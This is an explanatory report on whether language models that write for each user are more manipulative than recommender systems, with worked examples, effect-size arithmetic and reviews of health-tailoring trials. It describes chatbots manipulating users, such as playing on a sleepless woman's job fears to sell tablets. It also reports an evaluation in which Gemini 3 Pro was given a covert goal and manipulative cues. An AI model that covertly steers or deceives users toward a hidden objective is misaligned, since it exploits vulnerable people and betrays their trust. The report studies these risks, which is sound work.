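# Does writing content for each user make language models more manipulative than recommender systems?

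## Selecting content and generating it: what is being compared

Recommender systems decide which posts, videos, products or advertisements a person sees on an online platform. They work by selection, choosing and ranking items that already exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce new text. Per-user generation is when a service has such a model write for one person, using information about that person.

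Critics have accused both technologies of manipulating people, though the accusation against selection is older. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, date the wave of public concern to 2016, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal began to emerge. The data firm was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their psychological weak points. A campaign of this kind sends each group one of a limited number of advertisements. A language model could in principle write a different one for every voter, which may make it the more manipulative technology. But a chatbot differs from a feed in several ways, and only some of them involve writing for the individual.

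### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

A recommender system usually selects content in four stages, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses a quick, shallow computation to narrow the remaining items, sometimes billions of them, to a promising set. Ranking scores each candidate by the value of showing it to a particular user in a particular context, and re-ranking adjusts the order for side goals such as variety.

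The objective of the system, meaning the result that its training or instructions push it towards, enters mostly through the ranking number. On most platforms that number is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will interact with the item, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The social network X offers a concrete case. It released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the description that X (2026) published with the May update lists fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, muting the author and reporting the post. A model predicts from the user's past engagement how likely she is to take each one. Then:

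score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A calm video from a sleep clinic has a 4% chance of a like from our sleepless user, a 1% chance of a reply and almost no chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. A clip claiming that waking at three is a sign of organ failure has a 3% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.03 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.23 and ranks above the clinic's video. The score has no term for whether she sleeps better, so the system can rank the frightening clip higher without anyone having instructed it to frighten her. Whatever she does next is added to her engagement history and changes the next predictions.

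*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of selection, in which the system computes a score f(u, i) for user u and each item i in a candidate set, then shows the k items with the highest scores. The output is always a subset of the candidates, however good f is.

### From a question to a reply

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment from all the text so far, called its context, and adds one. Personal information usually enters through the context. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the user's instructions from what it calls personalised contexts, such as a profile (age, occupation, location), documents the user has written, and records of searches, clicks and purchases. A service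 can paste this material into the prompt, run a search that retrieves only the relevant parts, or train the model further on the user's data. Placing data in the context is attractive for large services because it requires no change to the model itself. However, long histories do not fit, so the system has to summarise them and loses some information (Gârbacea, 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*).

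Suppose the same woman now tells a chatbot that she keeps waking at three and asks what to do. Its context contains the company's standing instructions and a few notes from earlier chats, which record that she started a new job in spring, drinks coffee until late afternoon, and dislikes taking pills. The chatbot suggests moving her last coffee to noon, says that a new job often disturbs sleep for a while, and doesn't mention medication. She answers that she gave up coffee for two weeks and nothing changed. In its next reply, the chatbot drops the coffee advice and asks how long she stays in bed once she is awake.

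In similar notation, the system draws a reply from p(reply | instructions, data about the user, conversation so far), which contains no candidate set. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) contrasts selection from a fixed set of outputs with a personalised model, which has a different distribution of possible outputs for each user.

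### The worry, and the four differences inside it

The strongest form of the worry is that a model can write an endless supply of new messages for the woman, while a recommender can show her only the best of what people have already made. The model can use any detail in its context, including her new job and her dislike of pills, and it can answer her objections. Nobody else sees the exchange, so there is no public item for a journalist or regulator to find. Gârbacea favours personalised models but grants that a model fitted to a person's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could find the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that person's resistance, whereas older advertising and propaganda had to appeal broadly.

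El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that generative AI has a new risk profile because a system can adjust its strategy to the user's responses in real time, long use allows influence in increments too small to notice, and humans review almost none of the conversations. Cha notes that auditors can probe a conventional recommender with test inputs and get repeatable, countable outputs, but cannot get these from a personalised model. Users may be poor auditors as well, since according to *AI Watchdog* (2026) they often mistake manipulative chatbot dialogue for ordinary helpfulness.

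These points are not equally strong. A pool of billions of posts may already contain something very close to what a model would write for this woman. If so, the model's unlimited supply adds little. Feeds are private too, although others can usually look up each post in them. The point about objections seems the strongest, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise contrasts the static post with an agent that adapts its arguments over several turns. But a chatbot with no stored facts about her could also have answered the remark about coffee, so that advantage comes from conversation rather than from her profile.

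So there are four differences to keep apart, and each needs its own comparison.

| Difference | Meaning | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fit | The message uses facts about this reader | The same model with and without her data |
| General persuasiveness | The message works on whoever reads it | A model's reply written without her data against an existing article on sleep |
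| Conversation | The system responds to her answers | A chat against a single message from the same model |
| Objective | What training or instructions push the system towards | The same model and data, with instructions to sell her a supplement or to help her sleep |

In this research, tailoring means adapting a message to one individual's measured characteristics, as the chatbot does. Targeting means choosing which existing message to send to which group or person, as an advertiser does. The right comparison for a tailored message is a generic one, written without information about the recipient. The personalisation gain is the extra effect a tailored message has over the best generic message.

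An experiment that compares a printed leaflet with a chatbot that has access to personal data cannot measure that gain, because a win for the chatbot may be due to the data, the quality of the writing or the chance to reply. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations persuaded people considerably more than static messages did, while tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect.

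Neither technology has a built-in objective. A platform could rank posts by what users later said had helped them, and a company could instruct its chatbot to sell tablets. Training on users' reactions can also give a chatbot an objective much like a feed's.

### Systems that do both

Many real systems mix selection and generation. Well before language models, health researchers sent people letters that a program had assembled from passages staff had written in advance, based on each person's questionnaire answers. The program selected every passage, but the resulting letter might be unique. El-Sayed and colleagues cite computer-tailored nutrition education of the 1990s as evidence that tailored messages have advantages over generic ones, so part of the evidence on text written for each user comes from fine-grained selection.

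Generative models are now also part of some recommenders. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), all at the image-sharing company Pinterest, study such systems that don't involve chat. One risk they describe is that the system wrongly infers a sensitive attribute and then relies on it too heavily in deciding what to show. Hou and colleagues list other combinations, such as recommenders that write a personal explanation for each suggestion or hold a conversation about it.

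An advertisement beside a chatbot's answer combines selection and generation in another way. If the reply to our sleepless user mentions magnesium and an advertisement for magnesium tablets appears under it, a ranking system picked the advertisement, but the model wrote the argument for buying. Susser and colleagues raised a related complaint about native advertising, which is made to look like ordinary user content. They argued that it mixes commercial and non-commercial activity and so weakens a person's ability to deliberate about either.

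Checking whether the words in each part of a product existed before the user arrived is a more useful way to tell selection from generation than looking at the type of model. X ranks its feed with a transformer, a kind of neural network, adapted from its Grok-1 language model, but the output is still a list of other people's posts.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing beliefs or choices by any form of communication. Simon uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use the broad sense and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do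 so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

They also separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's judgement, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Honest advice can have a bad outcome, for instance when someone takes up a sensible diet and develops an eating disorder. They write, "There is little inherent process harm in personalisation." Someone with a history of burnout deserves reasons for rest that mention the burnout. But personalisation can make a manipulative strategy work better, as when a system uses fear on a person prone to anxiety.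 A system could use the sleepless woman's file to tell her honestly about her late coffee, or to manipulate her by playing on her fear of losing the new job in order to sell her tablets.

Susser and colleagues instead offer a philosophical account of manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They locate the harm in the process, so manipulation does some harm even when it is for the person's own good. In their example, an advertisement that shows a doctor's contact details to visitors of a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. If the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertisement goes only to people suspected of having depression at the hours when they are thought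 to feel worst, it is manipulative on their account. The advertisement's wording can stay the same, so selecting the person and the moment is enough for manipulation.

The main objection to the view that manipulation is hidden influence is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard not to notice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. This is a little strained, since a guilt trip can succeed even when the person notices it. It seems safer to define manipulation as influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them, hiding its aim or exploiting their weaknesses. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a separate reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes their claim about manipulation's harm to autonomy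 rather than their definition. It argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof.

Some definitions depend on whose interests the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on human-robot interaction, defines manipulation as steering that primarily serves the system's or designer's objectives rather than the user's reflective interests. That fits most of the cases people worry about, but it would exclude the well-meaning manipulator whom Susser and colleagues condemn. The objective is perhaps better understood as a cause of manipulation, since frightening the woman serves the objective of a system that earns from her purchase but not of one judged by her sleep. Gârbacea uses the word more broadly, arguing that giving everyone the same averaged model is also manipulation, through homogenisation. But a bland average reply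 may serve a user badly without deceiving her or exploiting a weakness.

On any of these accounts, the size of an effect does not show whether manipulation took place. A reply that sets out good evidence about sleep could change the woman's mind completely without bypassing her judgement. A reply that invents a medical endorsement is deceptive even if it leads only one extra reader in a hundred to buy the tablets, which would still mean 100,000 extra sales among ten million readers.

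*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read information cards. In one condition the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues; in another it had only the covert goal and was told not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The researchers call this change "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments contribute to it too.

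### How to read effect sizes

Studies of persuasion report their results in several units. The simplest is points on the scale participants used. In the British study that Simon describes, conversations with a model moved attitudes by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether that is a lot depends partly on how widely people's answers vary, and standardised measures take this into account.

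Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual answers. If the standard deviation were 25 points (an assumed figure), then d = 10 / 25 = 0.4. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples; with 20 people in each group, 0.40 becomes 0.39, and with hundreds the difference vanishes. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and for two groups of equal size the conversion is

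r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.4 / √4.16 ≈ 0.20

An r of 0.20 and a d of 0.4 can describe the same result, but a reader who compares them directly will think one study found twice the effect of the other.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 20% to 25% is 5 percentage points, although it is also a 25% increase. The same d can produce different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting percentage. If answers follow a bell curve and half of the control group supports a proposal, a d of 0.4 raises support to about 66%, a gain of 16 points. If only 5% support it initially, the same d raises support to about 11%, a gain of 6 points. Rare actions such as purchases or clicks therefore tend to show small changes in percentage points even when the underlying shift is fairly large.

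Relative percentages need the most care. Simon reports that conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a static message, depending on the model. If the conversation moved people by 10 points on the scale, the static message moved them by roughly 7, a difference of about 3 points.

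## How much can fitting a message to one person add? The arithmetic

Effects in percentage points (pp) are usually averages over everyone who received a message, but the gain from fitting a message to one person depends on its effect on that person. Let τ_i(m) be the effect of message m on person i, meaning the change in the chance that this person does what the sender wants. If a message about coffee raises one reader's chance of joining a sleep course from 20% to 26%, then τ_i(m) is 6 pp.

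Let M be the pool of messages a sender could use. The personalisation gain over the pool is

G(M) = E_i[max over m of τ_i(m)] − max over m of E_i[τ_i(m)]

where E_i is the average over all people. The part before the minus sign is the average effect when each person gets whichever message works best on them. The part after it is the average effect of the best generic message, which a sender would choose if everybody had to get the same one. G(M) can't be negative, and it is a ceiling, because it assumes that the sender knows every τ_i(m).

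### Differences between people are not enough

Suppose half of all readers drink coffee late and the other half go to bed too early. A message about coffee has an effect of 6 pp on the late coffee drinkers and 1 pp on the early sleepers. A message about bedtimes has an effect of 2 pp on the coffee drinkers and 5 pp on the early sleepers. Sending either message to everyone has an average effect of 3.5 pp. Sending each group the message that works better for it raises the average to (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 pp, so the gain from matching, G, is 2 pp.

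If the coffee message instead has effects of 8 pp and 3 pp, and the bedtime message 4 pp and 1 pp, readers still differ a great deal, but the coffee message is best for all of them. Matching would send everyone the coffee message, which is also the best generic choice, so G is zero. G is zero for any pool in which one message is best for everyone.

*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) compares two versions of an invented shop that sends each customer one of two texts. In the first version, the texts bring in an average of 24.5 and 26.5 per customer. Choosing the text by each customer's income raises the average to 26.9, which is 0.4 more than sending everyone the better text. In the second version, income changes the response to each text by the same amount as before, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Choosing by income then adds nothing,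 because the same text brings in more at every income level.

Published averages rarely determine how large G is. Suppose 30% of people join the course after message A and 32% after message B. If everyone who would respond to A would also respond to B, matching adds nothing. If no one would respond to both, perfect matching would bring in 62%, which is 30 percentage points more than sending everyone B. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (Galanter, Carone and colleagues, 2022) derives these limits for medical treatments. It also shows that choosing treatments patient by patient could still have a substantial benefit when outcomes vary about equally with and without a treatment. Some depression researchers had argued that the benefit would be small in that case.

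Estimates of G also depend on the baseline. Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* compared targeted political advertisements with randomly chosen ones in an experiment. A system can beat random choice without any personal data by showing the strongest advertisement more often, so such a comparison can overstate G.

### Ten messages, a thousand messages and a better writer

This calculation assumes n messages that are equally good on average. Personal fit is how much better or worse a message works on a particular person than on people in general. The calculation also assumes that fit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pp, and that a person's fit to one message gives no information about their fit to another. Since all the messages have the same average, G is the distance from the curve's average to the best of n random draws from it.

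*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives that distance as 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws, and *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives it as 3.24 for 1,000 draws. With perfect knowledge, matching therefore adds 1.54 percentage points for ten draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

No sender has perfect knowledge. Suppose the system's predictions of fit correlate at 0.2 with the true fit. If a message's predicted fit is two standard deviations above average, its true fit will on average be only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above. The system picks the message with the highest prediction, so its expected gain is 0.2 times what it would be with perfect knowledge.

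| Messages in the pool | Gain with perfect knowledge | Gain when predictions correlate 0.2 with true fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 pp | 0.31 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 pp | 0.65 pp |
| 10 billion | 6.45 pp | 1.29 pp |

A language model that has no information about its readers, but writes messages that are all 2 pp more effective than those in the pool, would easily beat both the ten-message and the thousand-message system at a correlation of 0.2. It would even beat perfect matching over ten messages, though not over 1,000. If the correlation stayed at 0.2, a matching system would need more than 10²¹ messages to gain 2 pp, so enlarging the pool is an impractical way to catch up. Better prediction is more promising, since a correlation of 0.62 would be enough with 1,000 messages.

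All these numbers, including the 2 pp, are invented. They illustrate how a chatbot could persuade far more people than a feed does, even if fitting the message to each person adds nothing.

### Three limits on the gain

In the example the gain is a product:

gain = r × σ × e(n)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true fit, σ is the standard deviation of true fit, and e(n) is the average value of the best of n draws.

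The term e(n) grows very slowly, only doubling as the number of messages goes from 1,000 to ten billion. This weakens the argument that a language model is dangerous because it can write unlimited messages, at least if the new messages vary no more than the old ones.

The term σ includes only the differences between people that change which message is best for them. Some people are easier to persuade whatever the message, but this raises every τ_i(m) for them by the same amount, so it cancels out of G. Shchetkina and Berman express this through ρ, the correlation between a person's responses to different messages, and show that for two equally good messages the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The same factor applies to larger pools if all pairs of messages are equally correlated. If responses vary by 1 pp in total but ρ is 0.8, the perfect-knowledge gains fall from 1.54 to 0.69 pp and from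 3.24 to 1.45 pp.

The researchers also measured the gain from personalising messages in two large field experiments with texts that encouraged flu vaccination. One, run with the retailer Walmart, had 22 messages and 689,693 people. The other had 19 messages and 74,811 patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. The researchers used five statistical methods to learn from 70% of the people which message to send to whom, then tested the resulting policies on the rest. At Walmart, the best generic message led to a vaccination rate of 31.2% and the best personalised policy to 32.4%. In the health systems, the corresponding rates were 31.5% and 37.3%.

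A gain of nearly 6 pp is large for a study whose messages raised vaccination by 1.8 pp on average, so 1 pp is too low a value for σ in some settings. But the 37.3% comes from the most successful of five methods, and the other four gained between 1.0 and 3.4 pp. The standard errors were also large, at 1.4 pp for the generic message and 1.8 pp for the best policy. The gain was probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

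Predictable differences between people were over three times as large in the health-system study, where the data included each patient's vaccination history, as in the Walmart study. When Shchetkina and Berman put that larger variation into their model of the Walmart study, the predicted gain rose from 0.4 to 10.1 percentage points. Using the health-system study's prediction error or number of messages instead barely changed the predicted gain.

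An r of 0.2 is not too pessimistic. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation with the real answers was 0.197, compared with 0.145 when the model had only 14 demographic facts per person. In the worked example with 1,000 messages, those correlations would yield 0.64 and 0.47 pp, so the hundreds of extra answers would add about 0.17 pp.

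Predicting the effect of a message is probably harder than predicting an answer. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done at the same moment without the message, so a system has no true τ_i(m) to learn from. Repeated experiments on the same people help. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) attribute about 80% of the gains from a marketing policy to responsiveness inferred from customers' earlier reactions, and the rest to observable characteristics. But their policy also contacted far fewer customers, so part of its advantage may come from choosing whom not to contact.

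### Relaxing the assumptions

Messages are seldom equally good on average. For two messages with independent fit and σ = 1 pp, perfect matching adds 0.56 pp if their averages are equal, but only 0.05 pp by Shchetkina and Berman's formula if one is 2 pp better. They also find that a larger pool can have a smaller G. When most messages are about equally good and a few are much better or worse, a larger pool is more likely to contain an outstanding message that suits nearly everybody best. The extra messages don't leave people worse off, but they make personal data less useful.

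Matching adds more if responses are skewed, so that most messages fit a person slightly badly and a rare one fits extremely well. If fit follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, with the same standard deviation of 1 pp, perfect matching adds 1.93 pp with a pool of ten messages and 6.49 pp with a pool of 1,000. Pool size then matters much more, provided the system can recognise the rare message that fits extremely well.

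A language model's drafts may also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that even different models often gave near-identical answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute its broader conclusions but confirm some of the sameness. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river, and the full set was about as varied as one split evenly among six comparisons. If 750 drafts of a persuasive message were only as varied as six independent ones, perfect matching would add about 1.27 pp instead of 3.15. The analogy is rough, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and adding a reader's personal details changes the prompt.

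The best argument for worrying about per-user generation seems to be that messages written around one person's circumstances might vary much more in how well they fit that person than existing posts do. Existing posts were mostly written for many readers, and no one has published an article for the sleepless woman with her new job, late coffee and dislike of pills. If σ were 2 pp for messages written around those facts, ten drafts would add 0.62 pp at a correlation of 0.2, almost as much as 1,000 ordinary messages. The generator's advantage would then come from how unusual its drafts are, and their number would hardly matter.

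But the effects of unusual messages are harder to predict. A recommender can learn from thousands of people's reactions to the same post, while a new text has no such record. Mistakes may also do more harm than in the worked example, where a useless prediction amounts to a random choice and does no worse on average than a generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found in donation experiments that appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones. If a correct guess adds 1 pp and a wrong one loses 1 pp, a system that is right 60% of the time gains only 0.2 pp.

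### Small averages and harm to a few

G is an average, and very different situations can produce the same value. Suppose a calm advertisement for sleeping tablets raises everyone's chance of buying by 1 pp. A frightening one raises it by 40 pp among the 1% of people who are most anxious about their health and has no effect on anyone else. The calm advertisement is the best generic choice, since the frightening one averages only 0.4 pp. A system that can identify the anxious 1% and show the frightening advertisement only to them averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.39 pp, so G is 0.39 pp.

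That is close to the 0.31 pp in the first row of the table, where the gain was spread over everyone. Here the whole gain comes from one person in a hundred, whose chance of buying rises by a further 39 pp. Ten million readers would make about 39,000 extra purchases. As with the psychiatrist's advertisement, selection alone can produce this gain.

Sales are also a poor measure of outcome harm. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) shows how an average can mislead even when it measures people's welfare directly. Suppose welfare follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, both with and without a new product, and the product raises the average by 0.2. If each person's welfare with the product is perfectly correlated with their welfare without it, everyone gains 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth lose 1.75 × √(2 − 2 × 0.9) − 0.2 ≈ 0.58 on average. An experiment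 couldn't distinguish these cases, because the two bell curves are the same in both and each participant is in only one group. *What's the Harm?*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, therefore calculates upper and lower limits for the share of people a change harms, using what is known about them beforehand.

Ordinary trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot improves sleep by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale for 99.9% of users and worsens it by 50 points for the rest, the average effect is slightly positive. At that rate, a service with ten million users would harm 10,000 of them, but a trial with 1,000 users of the chatbot would include only about one person it harms.

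Conversations with real chatbots suggest that such small fractions matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, a judgement about risk that doesn't establish that harm followed. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 involving such users.

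Questionnaires do little to identify susceptible people in advance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments on persuasion by AI. Within each experiment, a standard susceptibility scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When the three were pooled, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. A model trained on users' reactions might learn to single out susceptible people without a questionnaire.

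## Health messages written for one person: decades of tailoring trials

Health researchers tested personalised text against generic text decades before language models could write it. *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) pooled 88 computer-tailored programmes published between 1988 and 2009. In each, a person answers a questionnaire and a computer turns the answers into a letter, a web page or a series of text messages. These programmes rarely involved a conversation and usually had nothing to sell, so trials of them come fairly close to isolating the effect of fitting the text to the person.

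### How a program assembled a letter

Staff wrote a library of passages and a set of rules linking each answer to a passage. A common rule used the reader's "stage of change", their place on a five-step scale of readiness. For exercise, the scale runs from not intending to start in the next six months to having kept up a routine for at least six months. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) examined 12 tailoring studies, all of which relied on this scale. Under such a rule, someone with no plans to exercise might get a passage on the benefits of walking, while someone about to start might get help choosing days and routes.

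Most programmes also gave readers feedback on their own habits, for example by comparing the amount of vegetables they reported eating with the recommended amount. Broekhuizen, Kroeze and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials on the Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored…*, found such feedback in 81% of the physical-activity programmes and 84% of the nutrition programmes.

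Programmes of this kind are still running. *Efficacy of a Mobile Phone–Based Life-Skills Training Program for Addiction Prevention* (Haug, Boumparis and colleagues, 2026) describes SmartCoach, which sends Swiss teenagers two to four individual text messages a week for 17 weeks. The system is fully automated and uses no AI.

Suppose a letter has ten slots and staff have written five alternative passages for each. These 50 passages can be combined into 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different letters, which puts computer tailoring between selection and per-user generation. Unlike a language model, though, computer tailoring depends on staff anticipating each topic. The sleepless woman's questionnaire could lead to a passage on late coffee, but it could lead to one on her new job only if staff had thought to ask about new jobs.

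The number of possible letters probably mattered little without good predictions of which one would work. The rules for choosing a letter came mostly from general theories of behaviour. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023) found no strong evidence that any particular theory or tailoring strategy made a difference.

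### Average effects

*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed material with 58,454 participants. The average effect of tailoring on health behaviour was r = 0.074, or d = 0.15, which would raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 56%. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* (Cherian, Warlen and colleagues, 2025) reports, from Krebs and colleagues' data on 106,243 participants, that 56% of women had a mammogram with tailored material, compared with 50% without it.

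Web-based programmes did about as well as print, with an average effect of d = 0.14 across 40 studies and 20,180 participants. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) report that the average effects in the large tailoring reviews ranged from r = 0.06 to r = 0.10.

Their own meta-analysis covers motivational matching, which fits a message to people's goals, values or needs. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to someone who wants contacts and the benefit to society to someone with altruistic goals. Across 702 experiments with 206,482 participants, matching had an average effect of r = 0.20 (d = 0.40), at least twice the effect of tailoring in the earlier reviews.

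The headline figure is weaker evidence for the power of personal data than it seems, because many of the experiments matched the message to a product or a situation. For instance, they praised the taste of chocolate but the nutritional value of granola bars. An advertiser can do that without knowing anything about the reader, so it counts as general persuasiveness in this report's terms. Other experiments used an exercise to put participants in a certain frame of mind and then matched the message to it. The average was 0.17 when messages matched characteristics of the people themselves and 0.22 when they matched the context.

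Most of the results also concern attitudes and intentions. The main estimate for behaviour was r = 0.08 when participants reported it themselves, almost the same as for printed health material, and 0.18 when researchers observed it. The higher figure weakens the case that matching changes minds more than actions, but the two figures come from different studies, so the gap is hard to interpret.

Results varied widely between experiments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues calculate that 95% of future effects should fall between r = −0.38 and r = 0.66. Matching will therefore sometimes backfire, and the average of 0.20 does not reliably predict the effect of any single campaign.

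### What the control group received

A trial that compares a tailored letter with no letter also counts what a generic letter would have done, so the choice of control group makes a large difference to the result:

| Review | Comparison | Published effect | As d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues (physical activity) | No message | g = 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Hao and colleagues (physical activity) | General health information | g = 0.16 | 0.16 |
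| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (motivational matching) | A message that conflicts with the person's motives | r = 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (motivational matching) | A message unrelated to the person's motives | r = 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (motivational matching) | A generic message | r = 0.17 | 0.35 |

In the physical-activity trials, a little over half of the effect remains when the control group gets general information. This ratio is rough because Hao and colleagues pooled only 18 trials, with no more than ten in any subgroup, and the trials used different controls. The participants also had long-term conditions or were at risk of them, which may make it harder for them than for others to become more active.

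Control messages that conflict with the reader's motives are the most misleading. Suppose a neutral appeal raises the share of people who volunteer by 5 percentage points, an appeal to the reader's own values by 6, and an appeal to opposing values by 1. An experiment that compares the last two will find a difference of 5 points. But a charity that now sends everyone the neutral appeal would gain only 1 point by tailoring it to each reader's values.

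*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,101 American adults in which political appeals to the other side's values hurt persuasion more than appeals to the reader's own side helped it. In a companion experiment with 689 people, a message promoting volunteering was less effective the more it clashed with the reader's reasons for volunteering. The researchers conclude that a generic message may sometimes be better, since it avoids the clash without the expense of profiling anyone.

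Counts of successful trials don't show how large an advantage tailoring gives. Latimer and colleagues report that tailored messages beat a control message in 10 of 12 studies, but they counted a study as positive if the tailored group had a significant advantage at any one follow-up. *Computer-tailored physical activity behavior change interventions targeting adults* (Neville, O'Hara and Milat, 2009) found significant effects for 10 of 16 programmes.

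Broekhuizen and colleagues separate studies that compared tailoring with generic health education from those that compared it with no intervention. Of the five physical-activity studies that measured effects within three months, four found a benefit, all compared with no intervention. The evidence for tailoring is stronger at three to six months, when five studies found a small benefit over generic health education and six found one over no intervention. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* reports that tailored and non-tailored versions had similar results in six of 23 studies.

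Tailored messages often beat generic ones by a small amount. Even that amount may overstate the gain from personalisation, because the control leaflet is usually a reasonable one rather than the best. If a health agency tested twenty leaflets and kept the winner, tailored letters might not beat it by as much.

The SmartCoach trial was a different and harder test, because its control group already had a tailored programme. Haug and colleagues gave some of their 890 teenagers the original version and others a version with simpler language, more reminders and extra tailoring for students from families with roots outside the German-speaking countries. After six months, the groups did not differ significantly in drinking, smoking or cannabis use. They also completed almost the same number of activities, averaging 12.6 and 12.5 out of 38. The changes to the programme were modest and few students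 used these substances, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, it does not support the idea that each further personal detail makes a message more effective.

### Better materials, self-reports and fading

Tailored letters may also do better than generic ones because they are better made. If a team spends months on a tailored programme and gives the control group a stock leaflet, the trial compares effort as well as fit to the reader. Trials with closely similar materials are more convincing. *How effective is tailored print communication?* covers eight of them, and in six the tailored version changed behaviour more. Readers were also more likely to read tailored print and remembered it better. Better craftsmanship seems unlikely to explain all of these results.

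The number of contacts is harder to rule out. Broekhuizen and colleagues describe a trial by Heimendinger and colleagues in which tailored advice on fruit and vegetables worked when it came in four booklets but not in one. The later booklets may have fitted the reader better, or four reminders may work better than one.

Most trials relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour. All 12 of Latimer and colleagues' studies did so, and among the newer trials in Broekhuizen and colleagues' review, only 10 of 29 on physical activity and 5 of 34 on diet included an objective measure. Self-reporting could inflate the measured effect of tailored messages in particular, because someone who has just read that she walks less than she should has a reason to report more walking next time, even if she hasn't walked more.

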